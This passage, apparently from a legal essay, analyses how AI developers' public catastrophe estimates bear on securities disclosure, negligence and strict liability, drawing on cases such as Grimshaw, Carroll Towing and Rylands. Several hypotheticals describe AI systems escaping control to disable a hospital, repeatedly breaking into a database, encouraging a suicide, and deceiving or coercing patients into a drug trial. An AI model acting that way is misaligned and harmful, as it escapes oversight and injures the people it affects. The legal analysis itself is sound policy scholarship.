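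SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, disclosed less. The Straits Times counted 38 pages of risk factors in a main body of 277 pages, or 14 percent, compared with about 28 percent for Anthropic. Moneywise found that Musk was one of the main subjects, since he doesn't work for SpaceX full time. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* describes warnings that the Grok chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring regulatory trouble and damage the company's reputation. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX did mention threats that could wipe out civilization, but as a reason to settle other planets. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to warn IPO investors in such existential terms, which implies that SpaceX had not, despite Musk's public talk of the danger.

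Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". A shareholder could make the same complaint about his estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and SpaceX could give the same answer as Anthropic, that everyone had heard them.

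The warnings don't seem to have put investors off. On 17 November Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and a day later it settled on 980 million at $83. That price doesn't measure how likely investors think extinction is, because money would be useless after extinction, so the risk gives them no financial reason to pay less for a share.

### The Pinto and the cost of having calculated

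Before Anthropic filed, State of AI described the company's dilemma. If it described the risk as its staff did, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a document conceding that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it played the risk down, its head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. A company whose leaders and staff have never mentioned a probability doesn't face this choice. Critics can therefore argue that attaching duties to a stated probability encourages developers to say nothing or, worse, to avoid finding out how large the risk is.

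Lawyers who give that advice often have the Ford Pinto in mind. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car struck it from behind. The fuel tank caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that amount in 1981.

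The appeals court cited crash tests that had shown Ford the fuel tank was vulnerable, and evidence that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in rear collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour. It also cited an internal report recommending that Ford delay protecting its fuel tanks from 1974 until 1976, which would save $20.9 million.

Most people remember a different document, a 1973 analysis in which Ford staff compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollovers with the benefits. They counted 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Fixing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared this analysis for the federal safety regulator, using the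 regulator's own value for a life. The analysis covered rollovers in cars and light trucks across the whole industry, not rear-end collisions, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

The verdict is therefore weak evidence that jurors punish companies for analysing risk. Ford knew about a defect and sold the car anyway, which would have looked bad even without any calculations. A later case against General Motors is stronger evidence. In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu showed a Los Angeles jury a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The jurors awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to about $1.1 billion.

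### Viscusi's mock jurors

A verdict can't show what the same jury would have done if the company had made no calculation. The economist Kip Viscusi tried to find out by experiment in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a car company whose faulty electrical design caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have added $400 to the price of each of 40,000 cars, or $16 million a year, which works out to $4 million per life saved. The company kept the old design, and participants decided whether to award punitive damages and how much.

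Viscusi gave different participants different accounts of how the company had decided. In one version, the company had done no analysis. In another, it had valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded the victims' families, which made the safer design worth $3.2 million. In a third, it had used the regulator's value of $3 million per life, which made the design worth $12 million, still less than it cost.

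Participants tended to award more against a company that had analysed the risk than against one that hadn't. The company that valued life at $3 million also faced higher awards than the one that used $800,000, which is perverse, since the higher value gives a company more reason to fix its cars. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and thought the punishment had to exceed it to make an impression.

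The experiment is limited evidence about AI developers. Participants decided alone rather than deliberating as a real jury would, and no judge could reduce the award. They also punished a company for putting a price on a life, which may offend people more than an estimate of how likely a disaster is. In every version, the company left the danger in place. A developer that announced a 10 percent risk and then took expensive precautions might impress a jury, but Viscusi's scenarios didn't test this.

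The results do support a narrower worry that a developer may face heavier damages if it estimates a risk, considers a precaution and rejects it as too costly than if it had never made the estimate. Every developer that publishes a catastrophe probability and keeps building has rejected at least one precaution, which is to stop building.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi argued that companies had learned from the courts' hostility to risk analysis. He blamed that hostility for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before it recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. He was inferring the company's motive, and a company can neglect safety for simpler reasons. AI developers have also kept speaking about risk so far. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before his employer, Anthropic, made its filing, and the company still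 chose to warn of existential risk in it. State of AI notes that such warnings had been good for Anthropic's brand. If Anthropic loses a large lawsuit because of them, other developers may well decide that the publicity isn't worth the legal risk.

### Ways to protect candour

Judges can reduce the advantage of staying silent by expecting the same basic precautions from developers whether or not they disclose their risk estimates, and by asking what a company would have learned from reasonable testing. Four other measures would help, though each has drawbacks.

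If every frontier developer has to estimate the probability of the same event over the same period, none of them puts itself at a disadvantage by answering. Sceptics would have to state and defend their low numbers. Some companies would understate the probability or give a range from 0 to 100 percent, so the rule would need to require reasons and penalise estimates that the company knows to be false. In the United States, the rule would also face a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the law probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An estimate of the probability of extinction is also such an opinion. A law that requires a developer to publish its safety policy is probably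 easier to defend, because a policy mostly describes what the company does.

An independent body could question a developer's staff in confidence and publish the spread of answers, so that no manager could trace a high estimate to the person who gave it. Nuclear regulators have long used a similar method to assess earthquake risk. In 1997 a committee sponsored by American government agencies and the power industry set out procedures for questioning experts about seismic hazard at reactor sites, to capture the full range of defensible views instead of forcing a consensus. AI researchers have little comparable to the historical records that earthquake experts use, so the procedure would make their estimates easier to interpret but not much more accurate. A court would also have less to misuse, because a survey of 60 people is harder to present as the company's confession than a chief executive's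 remark.

**Limiting how plaintiffs can use an estimate.** American law already keeps some evidence out of court so that people won't be afraid to create it. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, but he can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the shop denies it. Congress also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. Viscusi wants legal protection for corporate risk analyses and pressure on companies to value lives more highly.

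Full protection would go too far for AI, since it would hide what a company knew even when it had ignored a danger it understood. A better rule would prevent plaintiffs from using a good-faith estimate as proof of recklessness if the developer had documented what it did in response. Plaintiffs could still use test results, incident reports, and any estimate the company had used to promote itself. A developer that attracts customers and recruits by talking about the danger shouldn't be able to keep the same statements from a jury.

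Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Soon afterwards, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

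California's SB 53, passed in 2025, partly closes this gap for employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Hubinger's job probably qualifies, but the law would not cover his post on X. Coxon trained models, so he might not have qualified even before he resigned.

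Anthropic's listing gives its staff another way to report concerns. Federal law forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An engineer who thinks the company's risk factors omit what the safety team knows can take the evidence to the SEC. But the SEC can act on it only if the omission misled investors, so an engineer who knows of a danger to the public that wouldn't hurt shareholders still needs a law like California's.

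## What reasonable care requires of a developer that expects disaster

A developer that has warned the public still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger. In the United States, negligence law bears most directly on that decision, and it covers AI companies without any new statute. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. A stated catastrophe probability is most useful for proving duty and breach. It does little to prove causation, and the plaintiff must still have suffered damage.

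Two of the leading analyses share an author, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide for developers and policymakers that he wrote with two colleagues, finds that careless developers already face considerable liability, but that nobody can be sure how courts in different states will apply old doctrines to AI. barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024) reprints these key findings. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a firmer position, defending negligence as the best foundation for suits over advanced AI against the many scholars who would replace it with liability without fault.

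### Duty and foreseeable harm

Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Anthropic therefore owes it even to people who have never heard of its products. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan thinks a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent has no claim against the developer under existing negligence law, and he wants courts to change that.

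A company whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at 25 percent can hardly call a disaster unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about misuse, since developers have publicly acknowledged that criminals might use their models to do serious damage. According to RAND, however, these dangers may be harder to call foreseeable because most of them have never happened. Some courts also refuse to hold a company liable for a crime committed with its product even when the crime was foreseeable, as in some cases against gun makers.

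The kind of harm matters too. Hubinger's estimate that AI could kill all humans would help a plaintiff whose hospital lost power because a model escaped its developer's control, but not the parents of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill himself. The parents would need evidence that the company knew about that danger.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

The usual test for breach comes from a shipping accident. On 4 January 1944 the tug *Carroll* was working among barges moored at a Manhattan pier when six broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

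The appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

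Applied carelessly to AI, the formula gives absurd results. If *P* is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and *L* is millions of lives, then *P* × *L* is larger than the cost of almost anything, including precautions that don't work. The facts of the case suggest a better version. Hand thought the bargee couldn't have prevented the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored him. He could only have called for help before the *Anna C* sank. The owner's failure mattered because of the loss that the bargee's presence would have averted, which was less than the whole danger of the harbour. In its marginal form, the test is therefore that a company owes a precaution if

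cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × *L*.

### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the loss would be $13 trillion. A precaution that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × $13 trillion, or $13 billion. Reasonable care requires the developer to take that precaution if it costs less than $13 billion, which is about a sixth of what Anthropic's share offering raised.

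The answer changes enormously with the inputs.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 0.01 points | Risk falls by 0.001 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 million | $13 million | $1.3 million |
| 1 million | $13 billion | $1.3 billion | $130 million |
| 8 billion | $104 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

The figures range from enough to pay for a few engineers to roughly a year's output of the world economy, which no company could spend.

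The speaker's own probability doesn't appear in the table, but it matters whenever a precaution removes a given share of the risk. For example, a safeguard might prevent one in a hundred catastrophes that would each kill a million people. That safeguard is worth $32.5 billion if the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, $13 billion at 10 percent, about $490 million at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and $13 million at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 percent. A developer that announces 10 percent and then rejects the safeguard because it costs a billion dollars should explain why, while LeCun's company could reject it and still be consistent with its founder's estimate. These figures assume the safeguard can affect the whole risk. If the developer is responsible for only a tenth of the risk, each figure falls to a tenth of its value.

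Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of an AI catastrophe. One expert could testify that a safeguard lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point and another that it lowers it by a thousandth, and neither could prove the other wrong. The formula works better for dangers that engineers can study directly, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. California's standard jury instruction doesn't mention the formula. It has jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation, so they would hear about the formula, if at all, from lawyers and expert witnesses.

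Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the calculation is easier. A developer faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, which reduce the risk from 2 percent to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent respectively. The cheapest reduces the expected loss by $2 billion. The middle one costs $40 million more and reduces the expected loss by another $1 billion, and the most expensive costs a further $150 million and reduces it by another $800 million. Reasonable care therefore requires the $200 million programme. A developer that stopped at $50 million couldn't defend itself by saying that it had removed three-quarters of the risk.

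### Whether stopping counts as a precaution

Closing down is also a precaution, but the formula seldom requires it. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If closing the company would cost roughly that much, and a catastrophe would kill a million people, closure would have to lower the risk by about 2.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Customers would also lose the company's products, so the reduction would have to be larger still. Cheaper safeguards come first, and each one that works leaves less risk for closure to remove.

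Because extinction is at stake, shutting down would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, leaving aside the lives that AI might save. But the developer's marginal risk may be negative, as in the earlier example of a careful firm racing a careless rival, and then shutting down would make everyone less safe. The argument for stopping is a poor one to put to a jury because it depends on whether the marginal risk is slightly above or slightly below zero, which nobody can measure.

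Delay is much easier to justify. If holding back a model for six weeks cost $5 billion, the delay would need to reduce the risk of a million-death catastrophe by only about 0.04 percentage points. A developer that already knows which tests it would run in those weeks has a strong reason to wait, and if it releases the model without running them, a plaintiff can point to a specific omission.

Lawyers disagree about whether a court could treat the decision to build or release a model as negligent. Courts usually judge how carefully someone carried out an activity, not how much of it they should have done. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route.

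The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is a fundamental weakness in applying negligence to AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes strict liability for some AI harms to avoid the difficulty of proving breach. In a later paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some disasters will come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take.

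Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball that struck a woman outside the ground, one judge said that people shouldn't play cricket where they can't do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also searched for AI developers that had argued in their defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company.

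Ramakrishnan is more persuasive about the release of a particular model. If tests showed that a model tried to escape and the developer released it anyway, a jury could easily find the release careless. Weil's point is stronger when the claim is that building advanced AI at all is negligent. *Lance* concerned a drug too harmful for any patient, while most people who use an AI model come to no harm. Ramakrishnan himself quotes the American Law Institute's advice that courts may refuse to hear a claim that merely manufacturing a product is negligent, because of the wider social interests at stake.

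### Knowing more than other people

The standard of care is objective. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer's neighbours warned him that his haystack might catch fire. He said he would chance it, and the fire destroyed two cottages. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own honest judgment, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. Under the same standard, an AI developer's honest belief that the danger is imaginary does not excuse it from taking reasonable care.

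Knowledge can raise the standard of care, however. A householder who knows that a stair is rotten has to do more to protect a visitor than one who had no reason to suspect it. American courts consider a defendant's superior knowledge and skill when judging whether they took reasonable care. Frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so reasonable care requires them to do what a careful company with the same test results and incident logs would do.

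The evidence behind an estimate of catastrophe counts as knowledge in this sense, but the estimate itself doesn't. If Hubinger's 10 percent is mostly intuition, it doesn't oblige Anthropic to act as if it knew the risk was 10 percent. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore use the number mainly as a reason to ask what Hubinger had seen, and then demand the company's records of it.

Ramakrishnan warns that a company has a reason not to investigate risks if knowing more would increase its obligations. He suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer injures someone and hadn't hired competent independent investigators to study that kind of risk. This would give developers a financial reason to investigate, but the penalty would apply only after someone was hurt.

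Knowing of a danger can also make a careless developer reckless. Under the American Law Institute's definition, a person is reckless if he knows of a risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and fails to take a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference to it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that knew the figures and refused to spend $10 million to prevent an expected loss of $2 billion would probably be reckless. If it bought the middle programme but refused to spend the last $150 million, which would prevent $800 million in expected losses, it would be negligent but harder to call indifferent.

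A stated probability can therefore show that a developer knew of a risk, which recklessness requires, but not that it neglected a precaution. The probability must also concern the risk the developer is accused of ignoring. Hubinger described the risk from current models as low, so his post would be weak evidence that Anthropic was reckless in releasing one of them. It would be much stronger evidence of recklessness if Anthropic later released a model able to improve itself without yet having a plan to align it.

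Recklessness can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to them if it defended a release by saying it had been unable to make the model any safer. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the wrong or approved it, so it matters whether a warning reached the people who decided on the release.

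### Tugs without radios

A developer accused of negligence will probably point out that its rivals do no better. Hand had rejected that defence 15 years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The crews of other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, and few tug companies supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

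Custom remains important evidence of what reasonable care requires. Hand himself allowed in the *Anna C* case that custom might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. According to the RAND findings, custom can hurt a defendant, because a developer that omits a safeguard most of its rivals use, and puts nothing comparable in its place, gives a jury strong evidence of negligence. Their examples of safeguards are tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring for misuse, and protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A careful company can thus raise the legal standard for the other developers by publishing a new safeguard that they then adopt.

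Following industry custom protects a developer less if its own people have called the industry's practices inadequate. Christiano wrote that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable. A plaintiff would quote him to show that the whole industry had lagged in taking precautions, as the tug companies had, even though he wasn't speaking for OpenAI's board.

Some scholars would rather judge AI developers as courts judge doctors. Choi's *AI Malpractice* considers whether developers should meet a professional standard of care. In medical cases, courts usually let the profession's accepted practice define that standard, so it could protect a developer that merely did what its peers did. The standard also requires a profession that agrees on what good practice is. Lawfare points out that reasonableness is a poor guide where opinion is deeply divided, and that attempts to define "reasonable"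 software development have failed for this reason. People whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from under 0.01 percent to 50 percent are unlikely to agree on which precautions are reasonable.

### What a jury would hear

A plaintiff could use Amodei's estimate against Anthropic under Rule 801(d)(2), and probably Hubinger's. Both could be admitted even though they are guesses, because the usual restrictions on opinions and on testimony without first-hand knowledge don't apply to a company's own statements. Expert testimony faces a stricter test. Rule 702 requires the plaintiff to show that the expert probably reached an opinion by reliable methods. A professor who proposed to testify that the risk is 10 percent might fail that test, in which case the jury could hear an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive but not from an independent scientist.

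Coxon had already left Anthropic when he wrote his posts, but a plaintiff could still use them to prove that someone had warned the company, provided the accident happened after he posted them. The rule against hearsay bars her from using them to prove that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives.

Anthropic could ask the judge to exclude any of these statements under Rule 403, arguing that the word "extinction" would frighten jurors far more than it would inform them. That objection would be strong in a case about bad medical advice but weak in one about an escaped model. If the judge admitted part of a statement, the company could insist that the jury hear the rest where fairness required it, including Amodei's estimate of a 75 percent chance that things go really well.

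### Whether the missing precaution would have helped

A plaintiff has to prove both that the developer should have done more and that the missing precaution would probably have prevented her injury. The Hand formula can require a precaution that probably would not have prevented it. In the million-death example, a safeguard that cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent is worth $13 billion, but it would prevent only one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. After a catastrophe, the developer could admit that it should have bought the safeguard and still argue that there was a 99 percent chance the catastrophe would have happened anyway.

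The plaintiff can answer that argument if she finds out how the disaster happened, because it may be the kind the safeguard would have stopped. With AI this can be difficult. Weil argues that models are so opaque that a plaintiff may be unable to show that more testing would have revealed the fault. A victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI at all. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no record of what people do with them, so harm from this riskier kind of release can be harder to trace.

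Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates how flexible courts are. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In another case, a captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have found him, but the court ordered full damages. These decisions would help a plaintiff against a developer that had skipped an obvious test. A court would be less likely to extend them to a developer that had skipped a safeguard everyone agreed was 99 percent useless, even if the safeguard cost little relative to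 its benefit.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to make breach easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a serious crime for a human, such as stealing or encouraging a suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone. Under his proposal, the victim of a rogue AI agent wouldn't need an expert witness, and the developer's p(doom) would hardly matter. No court has to accept the proposal, but Ramakrishnan is listed as a participant in an American Law Institute project to draft principles on AI liability for judges to use.

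### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

Negligence requires an injury, so the eight billion people whom a developer may be endangering now have no claim for damages. Even an incident that serves as a serious warning may not give anyone a claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without destroying anything, which forces the company to spend heavily on investigating the intrusion. He concludes that the company currently has no remedy in tort law. No jury would examine such an incident, even though it might be the best evidence anyone gets before a catastrophe.

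At the other extreme, the damages can exceed everything the developer owns. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has assets of $5 billion, so that is the most it can lose in a $200 billion disaster. Suppose a court would find anything less than the $200 million programme negligent. If the developer buys only the $10 million programme, it runs a 1 percent risk of losing $5 billion, so its expected total cost is $60 million. A company that cared only about money would expect to save $140 million by being negligent. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives such a company a significant incentive to choose the safer programmes, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak to make it choose the safest one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think ruinous damages are unfair.

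How well the threat of damages deters a developer also depends on the developer's own view of the risk. The RAND findings note that liability can't easily deter a company that discounts a serious danger because of its idiosyncratic opinions. An executive who thinks catastrophe almost impossible will hardly expect to pay for one, so the threat works best on companies that are already worried. For reasons like these, Ramakrishnan ends his defence of negligence by calling for regulators who can inspect developers before anyone is hurt. But the experts consulted for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* doubted that most of the 11 types of law and policy they considered would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and the study concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely soon.

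No one could sue a developer after human extinction, so it can leave that outcome out of its budget for legal liability. Negligence law gives it a financial reason to guard against extinction only where the same precaution also prevents accidents that people survive. Containing models during tests is one such precaution, because a model that escapes may do ordinary damage long before any model could do worse. A safeguard that would matter only against a superintelligence prevents no survivable accidents, so the threat of lawsuits gives a developer no financial reason to build it.

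## Liability without fault, and damages for harm that could never be repaid

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however much damage its model does. Strict liability would make it pay anyway. Gabriel Weil would go further and add punitive damages for smaller accidents, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened instead. A developer's own estimate of the danger could be relevant under either approach, but a court could not simply adopt it.

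### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

In 1860 water from John Rylands's new reservoir in Lancashire broke into old mine workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Rylands had to pay for the damage, although only his contractors had been careless. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that someone who collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must "keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

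American law developed a rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with a neighbour whose dynamite showers you with rubble, or whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions.

The American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts gives judges six factors to weigh together. An activity doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

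| Factor | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Developers' estimates support it, if they concern the model in the case |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Easily met for a catastrophe |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Developers' own statements conflict |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them |
| The location is unsuitable | Hardly matters, since a model can do harm far from its data centre |
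| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Depends on benefits that nobody has measured |

The Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces these factors to two requirements. The activity must pose a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage. Value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

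The requirement that an activity be uncommon could defeat a strict liability claim against an AI developer. Training a frontier model is rare, but the Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission as common because wires run to almost every home, even though few companies operate them. A developer could argue that its models are common for the same reason. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop this requirement and ask only whether an activity is dangerous. Until they do, wider use of AI will weaken the case for strict liability, even if the danger is growing.

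### What a developer's admission would prove

A developer that says serious danger remains however careful it is has conceded much of what the test for strict liability requires. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues for strict liability partly on the ground that AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would help a plaintiff more than his 10 percent estimate of catastrophe, because a high probability might reflect an expectation that people will be careless, while the lack of a plan suggests that care wouldn't be enough.

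Amodei's November essay would help the defence, because he wrote that with the right choices the risks can be very small. If that is true, building AI does not meet the test for strict liability, but a developer that makes the wrong choices is negligent. Anthropic would find it hard to argue in one case that care makes AI safe and in another that no amount of care could have prevented an accident.

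The admission also has to be about the model that caused the harm. Hubinger's warning was about future models, so it would do little to show that releasing a present-day chatbot is abnormally dangerous. And the test assumes reasonable care by "all actors", which presumably includes users. A terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help isn't taking reasonable care, so a developer's fear of terrorists doesn't show that the danger would remain if everyone took such care.

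A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil said courts could treat training and deploying some AI systems as abnormally dangerous without a radical change in the law. But he thought they were unlikely to do so for any kind of software as things stood.

### Training, releasing or running a model

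Whether strict liability applies may depend on what the developer was doing. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway sued a chemical company after a toxic liquid leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company strictly liable for shipping the chemical, because abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deal with.

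Releasing a model is the hardest activity to bring under the rule. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Gun makers have benefited from this distinction, and a developer whose customer misuses a model would rely on it too.

A developer that runs a model inside its own company can't blame a customer. If the model breaks out and disables a hospital, the case looks much like *Rylands*, in which a dangerous thing escaped from its keeper. The same could be true if a model escaped during training. Liability after a theft also has a precedent. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide their theft, and Alaska's highest court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable for the damage. A court that accepted the comparison could make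 a developer pay for harm done with a stolen model, however well the company had guarded it.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Strict liability alone doesn't cover a catastrophe too large to pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe happens. In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each patient's award, so that the developer pays the $2 billion as well.

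He wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. But his example achieves this only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 0.01 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is $1 billion of expected harm, and a 1 percent chance of an accident that courts can compensate. If the developer pays $1 billion only when that accident happens, its expected payment is $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. To make the two equal, damages for each such accident would have to be $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion.

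Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If the accident in the example would do $10 million of damage, its 1 percent chance of happening makes *C*ₜ $100,000. The first fraction is then 100 and the award is $100 billion, assuming the second fraction is 1. But Weil also says that estimating *C*ₜ only requires finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That would make *C*ₜ $10 million and the award only $1 billion. For the incentive to work, a legislature that adopted the formula would have to define *C*ₜ as expected harm.

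The second fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the risk of catastrophe. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average for all compensable injuries. A patient whom a system deliberately deceived would therefore receive far more than one harmed by an ordinary factual error.

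A $100 billion award is more than Anthropic raised in its share offering, so the developer might not be able to pay it. If the chance of a compensable accident were higher, say 50 percent, the award would fall to $2 billion. Weil's scheme therefore works best for dangers that cause frequent small accidents before a catastrophe, and worst for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous harm.

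### Whose probability the jury should use

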